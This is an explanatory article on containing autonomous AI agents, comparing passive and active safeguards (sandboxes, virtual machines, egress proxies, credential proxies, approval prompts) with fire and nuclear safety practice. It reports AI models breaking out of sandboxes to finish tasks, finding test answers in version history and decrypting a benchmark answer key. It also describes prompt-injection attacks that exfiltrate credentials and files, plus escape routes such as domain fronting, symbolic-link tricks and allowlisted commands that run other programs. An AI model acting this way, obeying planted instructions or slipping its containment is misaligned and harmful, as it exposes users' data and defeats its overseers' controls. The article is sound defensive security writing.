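# Passive and active containment of autonomous AI agents

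## Why autonomous AI agents need containing

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools to act on computers and online services without a person directing each step. People use agents to write software, manage calendars, fill in spreadsheets and configure other programs. Containment means limiting the harm an agent can do, whatever it is trying to do. Some methods set fixed limits, such as confining the agent to a closed-off part of a computer or never giving it a certain password. Others rely on a monitor that steps in when something looks wrong. Both approaches have long been used in computer security, and for even longer in protecting buildings from fire.

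### What an agent is

For years almost everyone who used the word "agent" meant something different by it, but a short definition has since gained ground. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, used the same definition in their security tests of four popular agents because it covers many systems yet is precise about how they run.

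On its own, the model only turns text into more text. A tool is a program whose use the model can request, such as one that reads a file, runs a command, searches the web or sends an email. The model writes out the request, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool. A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls. Everything the agent does to the outside world therefore begins as a request to software that somebody else wrote and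 can restrict, which makes containment possible.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an everyday example in its developer documentation. A programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file contains code for logging users in, and the tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The model first requests the command that runs the tests, and three of them fail. It then requests the contents of the code and test files. With both in its prompt, it requests an edit to the code and a second run of the tests, which all pass. The model reports the fix in one sentence and the loop ends, without the programmer having chosen any of the commands.

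Larger jobs follow the same pattern with many more steps. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 leading models could complete tasks with checkable answers that would take a human expert about a working week. The figure comes from the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which uses human working time to measure how hard tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A person trying to follow every step would therefore struggle to keep up.

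To do any of this, an agent needs access. According to Anthropic, when a programmer starts its coding agent, Claude Code, in a folder, the agent can work on the files in that folder and run any command the programmer could run. An agent often also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that show a service that a request is authorized. General-purpose assistants need more of them than coding agents do. Pirch and colleagues use the running example of a harmless request for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. But the same assistants, of which the open-source OpenClaw is the best known, hold their users' account credentials and can read their local files, and people already use them to control smart-home devices and trade shares. A service that receives a valid credential usually can't tell whether the owner or the owner's agent sent it.

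### Three sources of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering account by five Anthropic staff, sorts the dangers by where they start. One source is the user. Some users mean harm. Others carelessly ask an agent to get round a check that annoys them, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

A second source of risk is the model itself, which may take harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic's staff have seen Claude models break out of a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can access) to finish a task. They have also seen one model search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and another work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. In these cases the model was pursuing its task by a route that nobody had thought to block. Better models don't remove the problem, because although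 they misread situations less often, they are also better at finding unexpected routes. Some of this behaviour is hard to separate from what makes an agent useful. When a permission rule blocks one of Claude's tool calls, the model typically tries another approach, which is usually what the user wants.

The third source is an outside attacker, who may exploit conventional vulnerabilities in the software around the model. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw that were publicly catalogued within months of its release in November 2025, five of them critical. An attacker can also use a newer method, prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that the agent will read. This works because the agent's loop puts whatever a tool returns into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from text that merely looks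 like one. All four agents in the study mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. The planted instructions can be in a web page or the introductory file of a software project, even if the tool that fetched them has passed every malware check.

The categories overlap in practice. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's own defences, emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file holding the colleague's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The case involved an attacker, a user who unknowingly gave a harmful order, and a model that did as the user asked. It does not clearly belong to one category, but that hardly matters for containment, because the credentials are exposed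 whichever category applies.

### Likelihood and blast radius

The risk from an agent depends on two factors, how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Engineers call the second factor the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. For the agent that fixed the login code, the blast radius depends on what else it could reach on that programmer's machine, much more than on its skill at fixing code. If it could access only the project folder, the worst case is some lost work, but if the machine also held a key to the company's live customer database, the worst case is losing the database.

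According to Anthropic, training and safeguards have steadily made agents less likely to fail, but the damage a failure could do, or its blast radius, has kept growing. People trust an agent with more when it seldom goes wrong, and as it becomes able to do the work of a person or a whole team, withholding access means giving up more of what it could do. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. A year later, that level of access was routine and made Anthropic's developers more productive.

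The total risk from an agent can rise even as the agent becomes more reliable. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent fails badly on one task in a thousand, and each failure destroys ten hours of work. The expected loss is 0.01 hours per task. Its successor fails badly on only one task in ten thousand, but has access to systems whose loss would destroy ten thousand hours of work. If every failure causes that much damage, the expected loss is one hour per task, a hundred times higher than before. Real failures seldom cause the maximum damage, so the example exaggerates, but a falling failure rate alone can't establish that a deployment is getting safer.

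A more capable model can do more damage with the same access. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. The company expected that releasing comparable models more widely would become appropriate later, as defenders strengthened critical systems and safeguards improved.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for changes the agent makes to a remote database or a live website. Credentials give an agent access to these systems, so the access that adds most to the blast radius also tends to lead to the harm that is hardest to reverse.

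### Containment and alignment training

Developers try to make failures less likely mainly through the model. Alignment training makes a model more likely to do what its developers and users want and to refuse what they would object to. Written instructions and input filters serve the same purpose. These measures work well but do not prevent every failure. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when they could make a hundred attempts and adapt between them. The second figure matters more when attackers can easily retry.

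According to Anthropic's analysis, all these measures influence what an agent tends to do but don't change what it is able to do. Containment does change that. If credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, model or outsider can steal them from it. By contrast, an instruction not to open the credentials file works only as long as the model complies with it. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep their standing instructions, usually including some security guidance, in text files that the model reads, and text that arrives later can override them.

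The phishing test shows why even a well-behaved model needs containing. The instruction came from the legitimate user and looked like ordinary work, so there was little reason for the model to refuse it or for a filter to block it. Anthropic's engineers concede that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. They think only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack: a block on sending data to unknown addresses, and a sandbox without access to the credentials file.

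Containment isn't enough on its own, because an agent needs access to something to be useful, and containment doesn't protect whatever the agent can access. When Claude runs code inside the claude.ai chat service, it does so in a temporary environment on separate servers, with no access to the user's own files. It can do very little damage there, but its range of work is also very limited. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, gets access to a folder that the user selects. A misbehaving or hijacked agent could still ruin everything in that folder, and the main protection for those files is the model's good conduct. A firm boundary does let people supervise what happens inside it less closely, to the point of leaving a coding agent to run unattended.

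Anthropic advises building the boundary first, then training and steering the model within it. It is describing its own products, which calls for some caution, but its advice is easier to believe because much of the account concerns those products' failures.

Anthropic uses "containment" only for limits on access. More broadly, the word also covers monitors, alarms and emergency shutdowns, since these too limit the harm from an agent that has started to go wrong. But they work very differently from access limits, and the difference is easier to see in a building than in a computer.

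### A fire wall and a sprinkler

A fire wall separates a warehouse from the offices at one end, and sprinklers hang from the warehouse ceiling. If a fire starts among the pallets, the wall is already in place and will hold for a certain time, whatever caused the fire and whether or not anyone has noticed it. The sprinklers work only if heat reaches and triggers them and there is water in the pipe. If they do work, they spray the fire while it is still small and may save the warehouse, whereas the wall can protect only the offices.

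A fire door or a sprinkler system can be out of order for months without anyone noticing. Somebody wedges the door open to let a forklift through, or shuts the sprinkler valve for a repair and forgets to reopen it.

Fire engineers call a fire-resistant wall passive protection and a sprinkler active protection. Safeguards for AI agents can be divided the same way. A sandbox that doesn't contain the database key is a passive safeguard. A monitor that checks each command before it runs, and blocks those that look destructive, is an active one. The monitor can prevent damage inside the sandbox, which the sandbox itself can't, but only when it detects that a command is destructive.

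Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much to rely on passive safeguards and how much on active ones. Fire engineers have records of how often sprinklers have operated in real fires and how often fire doors were found wedged open. The record for agents is much shorter, though it includes a series of incidents in 2026 in which safeguards of both kinds failed. The comparison with fire is imperfect, partly because an agent can search for gaps in its containment and a fire can't. Still, fire records can help show which kind of safeguard people can rely on, against which harms, and in what combination, while computer security has not had time to build up a similar body of evidence for agents.

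## What makes a safeguard passive or active

Fire, chemical and nuclear engineers all divide safeguards into passive and active. They agree on easy cases, such as a concrete wall (passive) and a smoke alarm (active), but disagree about relief valves and self-closing doors because their definitions combine two questions. The equipment question is whether the safeguard needs a moving part, power or a signal to work. The judgement question is whether somebody or something has to recognise correctly that the present event is harmful. The two questions usually have the same answer in a building but often have different answers in software.

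### Definitions from three older fields

ISO's *Fire safety* (2023), an international standard vocabulary, defines active fire protection as methods that work through "detection and/or suppression of the fire" and need some motion or response to start them. Its examples are applying water spray or halon gas and controlling ventilation. Passive protection doesn't need to be started. *Strike the Right Balance between Active and Passive Fire Protection*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists fire-rated walls and doors, insulation, drainage sumps and the low walls around storage tanks as passive protection. These contain or slow a fire, while active systems cool equipment and put fires out.

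Some safeguards classed as passive don't fit the definition. *Guide to Passive Fire Protection in Buildings* (Soja, 2022), a New Zealand guide, describes passive protection as working "simply by being there". But it also classes as passive fire doors that swing shut automatically, shutters that close off openings and dampers that seal air ducts. All of these move, and they protect nothing until they have closed. Fire engineers probably group them with walls because each one fills a hole in a wall.

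Chemical engineers rank four safety strategies, which *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) illustrates with a lawn mower. Replacing the mower with a string trimmer is the inherent strategy, because it removes the blade. The metal deck over a mower's blade is passive, because it keeps hands and feet away with no sensor or moving part. A switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is active, as are sprinklers and car air bags. Training the operator to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural. Hendershot ranks the strategies from most to least reliable as inherent, passive, active and procedural, says this order holds "usually (but not always)", and thinks most real systems need several of the four.

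US law uses the same vocabulary, but it doesn't consistently separate a safeguard's need for energy from its ability to detect and respond to problems. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), as amended up to June 2026, define active measures as those that rely on energy "to detect and respond to process deviations". This definition requires both energy and detection. A separate entry defines active mitigation as anything that needs human, mechanical or other energy input to function, with no mention of detection. A fan that runs continuously to carry off leaking gas fits only the second definition, because it needs power but detects nothing. Wolters Kluwer's *Barrier types*, a guide to classifying safeguards, puts such devices in a separate class called "continuous hardware".

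The most careful attempt to define passive safety came from nuclear engineering. Reactor designers in the 1980s were advertising "passive" safety without agreeing on what it meant, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened specialists to define it. The resulting report, *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), defines a passive component as one that "does not need any external input to operate". A safety device needs a signal or a change in conditions to start it, power to move from its normal state to its protective one, and the means to keep operating afterwards. It is passive if it supplies all three itself.

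The specialists had first tried defining "passive" as "no moving parts", but that forced them to list exceptions, such as the rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts when the pressure gets too high. They agreed to call rupture disks passive. Some members objected to calling check valves, which let fluid flow only one way, passive, mostly because they doubted the valves were reliable enough. The group then decided that the label should depend on how a device works, not on how reliable it is. It also accepted that passivity comes in degrees and sorted these into four categories.

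| IAEA category | What moves | What starts it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Nothing, since it is always in place | Metal cladding around nuclear fuel; hardened buildings |
| B | Fluids only | Conditions inside the plant | Cooling by natural circulation of air or water |
| C | Mechanical parts, with or without fluids | Conditions inside the plant, such as pressure | Relief valves; rupture disks; check valves |
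| D | Fluids or mechanical parts | A signal from outside the device | Control rods that drop by gravity when an automatic system releases them |

In Category D, which the IAEA calls "passive execution/active initiation", an outside signal may start the device, but the energy must come from a store such as a battery or a raised tank of water. The valves that start it may operate only once, and nobody may start it by hand.

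Even careful definitions conflict across fields. The IAEA counts relief valves and rupture disks as passive, while AIChE's *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter in a standard handbook for chemical plants, lists them as active. The IAEA classifies devices by where their signal and power come from, but chemical engineers care more about whether a device has to respond to anything. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, gives their rule of thumb for a layer of protection, "Detect, Decide, Deflect", and adds that "even an analog device must decide". Only passive layers, such as dikes, don't have to detect or decide.

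### Why judgement is the better test for agents

On the judgement test, a safeguard is passive if it holds without anyone or anything recognising that the present event is harmful. It is active if it works only when a detector recognises a harmful event and a response follows. In practice, it helps to ask whether the safeguard is supposed to tell harmful events from harmless ones. A relief valve isn't supposed to do this, because it limits pressure and opens at a set pressure whatever the cause. It is therefore passive on this test despite its moving parts, and the IAEA also classes it as passive.

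The equipment test is of little use for agents because it classes almost every software safeguard as active. A sandbox and a monitor that reads the agent's commands are both programs running on powered chips, and the sandbox has to act each time the agent tries to open a file. An unplugged cable is one of the few safeguards that would count as passive. Dependence on power also matters less than it does in a reactor. Nuclear engineers care so much about where the power comes from because the fuel keeps producing heat after the pumps stop, whereas an agent stops when its computer does.

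Protection against agents is most likely to fail where it relies on judgement. A fire can be detected by its heat and smoke, but an agent's harmful actions can be the same actions it performs all day for good reasons, as they were in Anthropic's phishing test. A block on unknown addresses would have worked there because it doesn't depend on telling a harmful request from an ordinary one.

There is still a good case for asking about equipment, because parts break and people leave them switched off. Dowell describes automatic shut-off systems that could not have worked because someone had closed the valve leading to the sensor or had left the system in bypass after a repair. Even perfect judgement would not have helped in those cases. In Dowell's experience, very few systems rated at the second or third of four standard reliability levels deliver more than the first, because the people who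 design and maintain them ignore such errors. This is one consultant's impression, not a survey, but it supports a common view among fire engineers. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Choosing active and passive fire protection systems* places safeguards on a spectrum and argues that the more moving parts and sensing equipment a system has, the more ways it can fail.

The same is true of software. Anthropic found that the isolation programs the industry had been hardening for years were dependable, and that the weak component was a proxy it had written itself. The equipment question is also easier to answer than whether a device "judges", which people can argue about for a long time. The IAEA's specialists wanted a criterion that anyone who understood a component could apply quickly.

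These are good reasons to ask about equipment as well, but not to classify a safeguard by it, because a broken part and a mistaken judgement need different remedies. An engineer can test whether a proxy blocks unlisted addresses by sending a request to one. If the proxy blocks it, the engineer has good reason to expect it to block other unlisted addresses until somebody changes its software or settings. No comparable test can establish that a monitor will recognise the next harmful command, because that command may be unlike any the engineer thought to try.

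### Hard cases

A sprinkler head contains a small glass bulb that bursts in the heat and releases the water. The head needs no electricity or outside signal, so taken alone it resembles the rupture disk in the IAEA's category C. Hendershot nevertheless calls sprinklers active, which is right under the judgement test. Manufacturers choose the bursting temperature to distinguish a fire from hot weather, but imperfectly, since a smouldering fire can fill a room with smoke long before the ceiling gets hot enough to burst the bulb. Even so, detecting a fire is about as easy as detection gets, because heat is closely tied to fire and hard to hide. A sprinkler's good record is therefore weak evidence that a monitor for agents will do as well.

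In many buildings an electromagnet holds a fire door open. When the alarm sounds, the magnet releases the door and a spring closes it. This safeguard is partly passive and partly active. The closed door is as passive as the wall around it, but closing it depends on a detector sensing the fire, much as in the IAEA's category D. The door also closes if the magnet loses power, which makes it fail-safe in the IAEA's sense, because the failure itself leads directly to a safe condition. But it is fail-safe only against loss of power; if the detector misses the smoke, the door stays open. A network link that an alarm cuts works the same way. Once cut, the link is a firm barrier, but it gives no protection until somebody or something notices the problem.

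A network proxy that admits only listed destinations is passive. Every request passes through it, as with a monitor, but it only compares the address with a list. It blocks any request to an unlisted address, whatever the request contains. Whoever writes the list decides in advance which destinations to allow, and may decide badly. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can't run without contacting Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on its list. A report from outside the company described how instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload a user's files to that address, but into an attacker's account. The proxy worked as designed and let the upload through. Anthropic now regards each entry on such a list as permission for everything the agent can do at that address.

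Replacing a proxy's allowlist with a blocklist changes it from a passive safeguard to an active one, because it then protects only against sites that somebody has already recognised as malicious. This is true even though the software may be almost identical.

A rate cap, such as a ceiling of 100 customer records an hour, is also passive. It slows theft and legitimate work equally. Its weakness resembles one that Dowell describes in dikes, the low walls that catch spills from storage tanks. Engineers often size a dike to hold 110% of the largest tank inside it. That is enough to contain a leak from the tank, but if a pipeline keeps filling the tank while it overflows, the dike eventually overflows too, unless somebody notices and shuts the pipeline. Similarly, an agent capped at 100 records an hour can take 7,200 in three days, so the cap limits the total loss only if something ends the run.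 A fixed time limit would do that passively. If a person has to notice and stop the run, the protection as a whole is partly passive and partly active.

Whether a safeguard is passive or active depends partly on which harm it is meant to prevent. A spending limit that stops the agent is passive as a limit on cost, even though it resembles an automatic shutdown in that a counter reaches a threshold and triggers a response. The counter measures the money that the limit protects, and the limit stops an agent doing excellent work just as readily as one that has gone wrong. People also use spending limits to catch other problems, such as an agent stuck in a loop or one that an attacker has hijacked. In those cases spending is only a symptom of the problem, and a hijacked agent can do a lot of damage while spending little. Used this way, the limit is a crude detector and therefore active.

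A switch that cuts an agent's access unless a person renews it is also a mixed case. Suppose access lapses every eight hours. The limit on the first eight hours is passive, because access lapses even if everyone is asleep or has forgotten the agent exists. Each renewal after that depends on a person judging that things are going well, and someone who renews out of habit has in effect granted permanent access. The switch is still much better than a credential that remains valid until an administrator revokes it, where protection begins only when somebody realises that something is wrong.

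A model that approves or blocks each command is an active safeguard because it protects only when it correctly recognises a bad command. It may run on every command, before any harm is done and with no person involved, so it can look like a gate. Anthropic estimates that its own version catches roughly 83% of overeager actions.

A model that can influence whether a passive safeguard applies can undermine it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The sandbox itself is still passive, but the protection depends on judgement for any command that might get an exception. In the first version of Claude Cowork, by contrast, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer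 with its own operating system), and no component had the authority to let anything out.

A human approval prompt is an active safeguard, because it works only if the person recognises the bad request among the good ones. It has a passive side, since nothing happens until somebody answers, but this hardly matters in practice because people do answer. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the prompts they saw. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show that users approved anything harmful. But Anthropic also found that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Chemical engineers might class the prompt as procedural, the lowest category in their ranking of safeguards.

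### What passive does not mean

Passive safeguards are easily confused with inherently safe designs. A design is inherently safe against a hazard if that hazard is absent. The IAEA's example is a plant with nothing combustible in it, which can't catch fire whatever else goes wrong. The equivalent for an agent is never being given a dangerous power. Suppose a company wants to prevent an agent from deleting its customer database. If the database key is on the same machine but outside the sandbox, the sandbox is a passive barrier between the agent and the key, and a flaw in it would expose the key. If the only key on the machine allows reading but not deleting, escaping the sandbox wouldn't give the agent a way to delete the database.

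Every inherently safe design passes the judgement test, because it works without anyone having to recognise anything, but some designs that pass it are not inherently safe. Training slides by Chilworth Technology, a process-safety consultancy, warn that people often confuse passive safeguards with inherently safe designs, and that passive devices can deteriorate or fail under conditions they weren't built to withstand. Inherent safety applies to one hazard at a time. An agent with no network connection can't send files to a stranger over the internet, but it can still ruin every file in its folder.

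A deterministic safeguard can be active, though people use "deterministic" as if it meant passive. A deterministic rule gives the same result every time for the same input. Anthropic contrasts hard boundaries with probabilistic defences, which always miss something, but a fixed rule isn't necessarily a hard boundary. A filter that blocks every command containing the word "delete" is deterministic, but it will miss the same deletion written another way. It is an active safeguard because its purpose is to recognise harmful commands, even though it uses a very simple test. The IAEA uses "deterministic" in a different sense, for safety that can't fail at all. Only inherent safety qualifies in that sense, because even a good wall has some chance of failing.

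Both passive and active safeguards can prevent harm or limit it. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) describes barriers as means to "prevent, control, or mitigate" accidents, and treats passive or active as a separate way of classifying them. A missing credential prevents harm passively, while a fire wall passively limits harm that has already begun. Hendershot's example of active prevention is a switch that detects a tank about to overflow and stops the pump. Sprinklers are also active, but they do nothing until there is a fire. A model that blocks a destructive command before it runs is preventive, but it fails to prevent harm if it mistakes the command for a harmless one.

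## Limits on what an agent can reach

The most direct way to limit the damage an agent can do is to put files, networks and credentials out of its reach. Most of the tools for this are older than AI agents, because operating systems have long had to stop programs from interfering with each other. Each tool limits something specific and relies on an assumption that can turn out to be false.

### Process sandboxes and containers

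A running program, or process, has to make a system call to open a file or send data over a network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process sandbox is a set of extra rules that the kernel applies to these requests. The rules also cover any process that a sandboxed process starts, so an agent can't escape them by writing a script and running it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a command run in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections to approved sites. No sites are approved at first. But by default the command can read nearly everything on the computer, including files that hold credentials.

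Users also have to turn the sandbox on. If it can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a stricter setting is on. The sandbox covers only shell commands, the text commands that run programs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, and so do add-on programs that supply more tools. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore calls it insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends a boundary around the whole agent.

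A container is one way to limit what an agent can reach. Linux can give a group of processes its own file system, process list and network connections. A program in the container can't open the host machine's other files, because no path inside the container leads to them. In an example from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the container also has read-only access to the code, no network connection, no administrator rights and at most 2 GB of memory.

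Process sandboxes and containers depend on the host's kernel having no flaw an agent could exploit, because the processes inside them still make system calls to that kernel. This is hard to guarantee, and *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites the example of Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and had been in the kernel for nearly a decade.

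A program called gVisor reduces this exposure by intercepting a container's system calls and handling most of them itself. Malicious code would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic puts the resulting slowdown at almost nothing for pure computation, about twofold for simple system calls, and 10- to 200-fold in the worst cases, when a program constantly opens and closes files.

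### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer (the host) among virtual machines. An agent that exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel gains control of the virtual machine but not of the host. To control the host, it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the code that simulates disks and network cards.

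Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation it describes, but warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its safety depends on the quality of the hypervisor and the simulated devices. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel.

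Even a perfect hypervisor can't protect what people share with the virtual machine. An agent usually needs some of the user's files, so someone has to share a folder, but sharing the entire home folder would undo most of the benefit. Even a single shared folder can expose other files if it contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, which may be outside the folder. Anthropic found that the software must follow each link to its real destination before checking whether the agent may go there. If it checks first, the agent can use the link to leave the folder.

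### Outbound connections

Egress control limits which outside destinations a program can send data to. The strict form, default-deny, blocks every destination that isn't on an approved list. Engineers usually build it by removing the agent's ordinary network connection and leaving a single path to a proxy that enforces the list. In a cloud data centre, they can put the agent on a private network with no link to the internet and set the firewall to block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. A program that doesn't use the proxy then can't connect to anything.

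Limiting what an agent can reach restricts where stolen data can go, no matter who tries to send it. It also stops an intruder from connecting the agent's machine to a server that issues further commands.

The proxy has to identify a connection's actual destination, but Claude Code's built-in proxy by default relies on the site name that the requesting program supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, in which a program names an approved site on the outside of an encrypted connection and a different site on the inside. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can catch this, but someone has to set it up and make the programs in the sandbox trust its certificate.

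### Segmentation

An agent without internet access may still be able to reach other computers on its local network. Segmentation divides an organisation's network so that a breach of one part doesn't open the others. The security company CrowdStrike runs agents that practise hacking. According to its *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, these agents work on an isolated part of the network, and riskier experiments run in separate cloud accounts with their own restricted identities.

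*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two authorised attacks by IBM researchers on proprietary agent products in 2025. The first product was an assistant that fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing software. The researchers planted instructions in a bug report and gained control of the container in which the assistant ran. With no segmentation to stop them, they could then reach internal storage that held copies of other repositories (collections of project code) registered with the service.

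The second product let users build their own agents. Its containers didn't limit outbound connections, and some data persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read another's data. Both products' containers did little to confine an intruder, though two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are.

The first product's developers trusted their cloud infrastructure because it had safely hosted ordinary applications. Those applications do a fixed set of things, but an agent may write and run new code on a stranger's instructions. Segmentation also works only if the segments share nothing an intruder could use to cross between them, and shared storage is easy to overlook.

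### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent can't leak a credential, such as a password or key, that it has never had, but it may need one to do its job. The usual solution is to keep the credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential. The proxy checks the destination, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the response.

Anthropic adopted this design for a service that runs agents on customers' behalf. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version kept the credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. To get them, an attacker only had to plant an instruction that persuaded Claude to look around its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving each credential narrower powers, but decided that this would require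 guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited credential, and that the guess would become less reliable as Claude improved. So it moved the credentials to places that code in the sandbox can't reach.

Having a proxy add the key to an agent's requests keeps an attacker from stealing the key, but not from misusing it. If the proxy adds the key to any request that publishes code, a hijacked agent can still publish malicious code for as long as the session lasts, though the attacker can't use the key afterward from another computer.

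The protection also works only if the agent's environment contains no copies of the credentials. Anthropic's guide lists ten kinds of file that often hold secrets, such as settings files and private keys, and warns that an agent with read-only access to a folder can still read any of these files in it.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these limits differently in three products, partly based on how much supervision it can expect from the user. Claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container. The user has nothing to supervise, and the container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers isolated from each other.

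Claude Code works on a programmer's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic assumed programmers could judge these requests, but their attention slipped within weeks, and the company added an optional sandbox.

Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to understand shell commands, so it has run the work inside a virtual machine from the start. The virtual machine can access a folder the user selects and a folder of Claude settings. The selected folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Users' credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets only a limited session token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

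The table shows what an attacker with complete control of the agent could reach through the commands it runs, if the boundary itself held.

| Design | Files it could read | Files it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai: temporary container on a server | Those in the current session | The same files, which disappear after the session |
| Claude Code, sandbox off | Everything the user can read | Everything the user can change |
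| Claude Code, sandbox on with default settings | Nearly everything on the computer | The project folder and a temporary folder |
| Claude Cowork: virtual machine on the user's computer | The shared folders | The shared folders, unless they are read-only |

In all three products, connectors and other add-on tools let the agent do whatever those tools can do. The Cowork row describes the intended boundary, but by July 2026 researchers had reported ways through it. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers one. *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (SC Media, 2026) covers another, which Anthropic doesn't regard as a security flaw.

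Anthropic's comparison gives the blast radius of sandboxed Claude Code as the local workspace. That is about right for the direct damage shell commands can do, but it leaves out what they can read. A stolen cloud password may harm a company far more than a ruined project folder. Unless the user has also hidden the file containing the password, only the empty list of approved sites prevents a hijacked command from sending the password to a stranger.

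### The phishing exercise

In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent the employee's credentials to the attacker in 24 of 25 runs, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this prompt worked reliably but doesn't measure how often phishing in general would succeed. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with the limits in place. Its conclusion rests on how the limits work. If there is no route to the attacker's address, Claude can't send the credentials there, however convincing the email is. That argument is sound, provided that nobody can open a route during the attack.

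Claude Code's default sandbox settings wouldn't have guaranteed that. They leave the credentials file readable. When a command tries to reach an unlisted site, Claude Code usually asks the user whether to allow it, so the last defence is the judgement of the user, whom the attacker had in this case already fooled into running the prompt. A stricter setting refuses every unlisted site without asking, which makes the block on sandboxed commands a passive safeguard.

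### The approved domain

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes a way to steal files from Cowork without breaking its boundary. Cowork could connect only to a short list of sites. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list was meant to stop planted instructions from sending users' data away.

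In this attack, hidden instructions led Claude to upload a user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic's own address. It worked because the file with the instructions also contained a key to that account, and the proxy checked only where the request was going, not whose key it carried.

Anthropic had put its own address on the list so that Cowork could send text to Claude, but this also allowed every other function at that address, including uploads to anyone's account. Much bigger sites have the same problem. A coding agent may need GitHub to download software, but GitHub also lets people publish, and Anthropic's documentation warns that approving such a broad domain can make it possible to steal data through it.

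Lists of approved commands have the same weakness. The bug-fixing assistant that Eykholt and colleagues attacked could run only commands that its developers had approved because it often needed them. Two of these commands, one for editing text and one for finding files, have little-known options that run other programs, so approving them in effect allowed the assistant to run any command.

The remedy is to approve operations instead of sites. Anthropic added a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. Similarly, CrowdStrike lists the operations its agents may use and checks the details of each request, so that an agent can't use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden destination. Such lists take more work to write than a list of sites, and whoever writes them has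 to know what each service can do.

### Where the enforcement sits

A limit does little to contain an agent that can change it. On an ordinary computer, the kernel runs with privileges that other programs lack, so a program can't rewrite the rules that confine it. Many agents lack this separation. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may be able to take over the checks as well. One of the four, NemoClaw, largely makes up for this by running the whole agent inside a sandbox.

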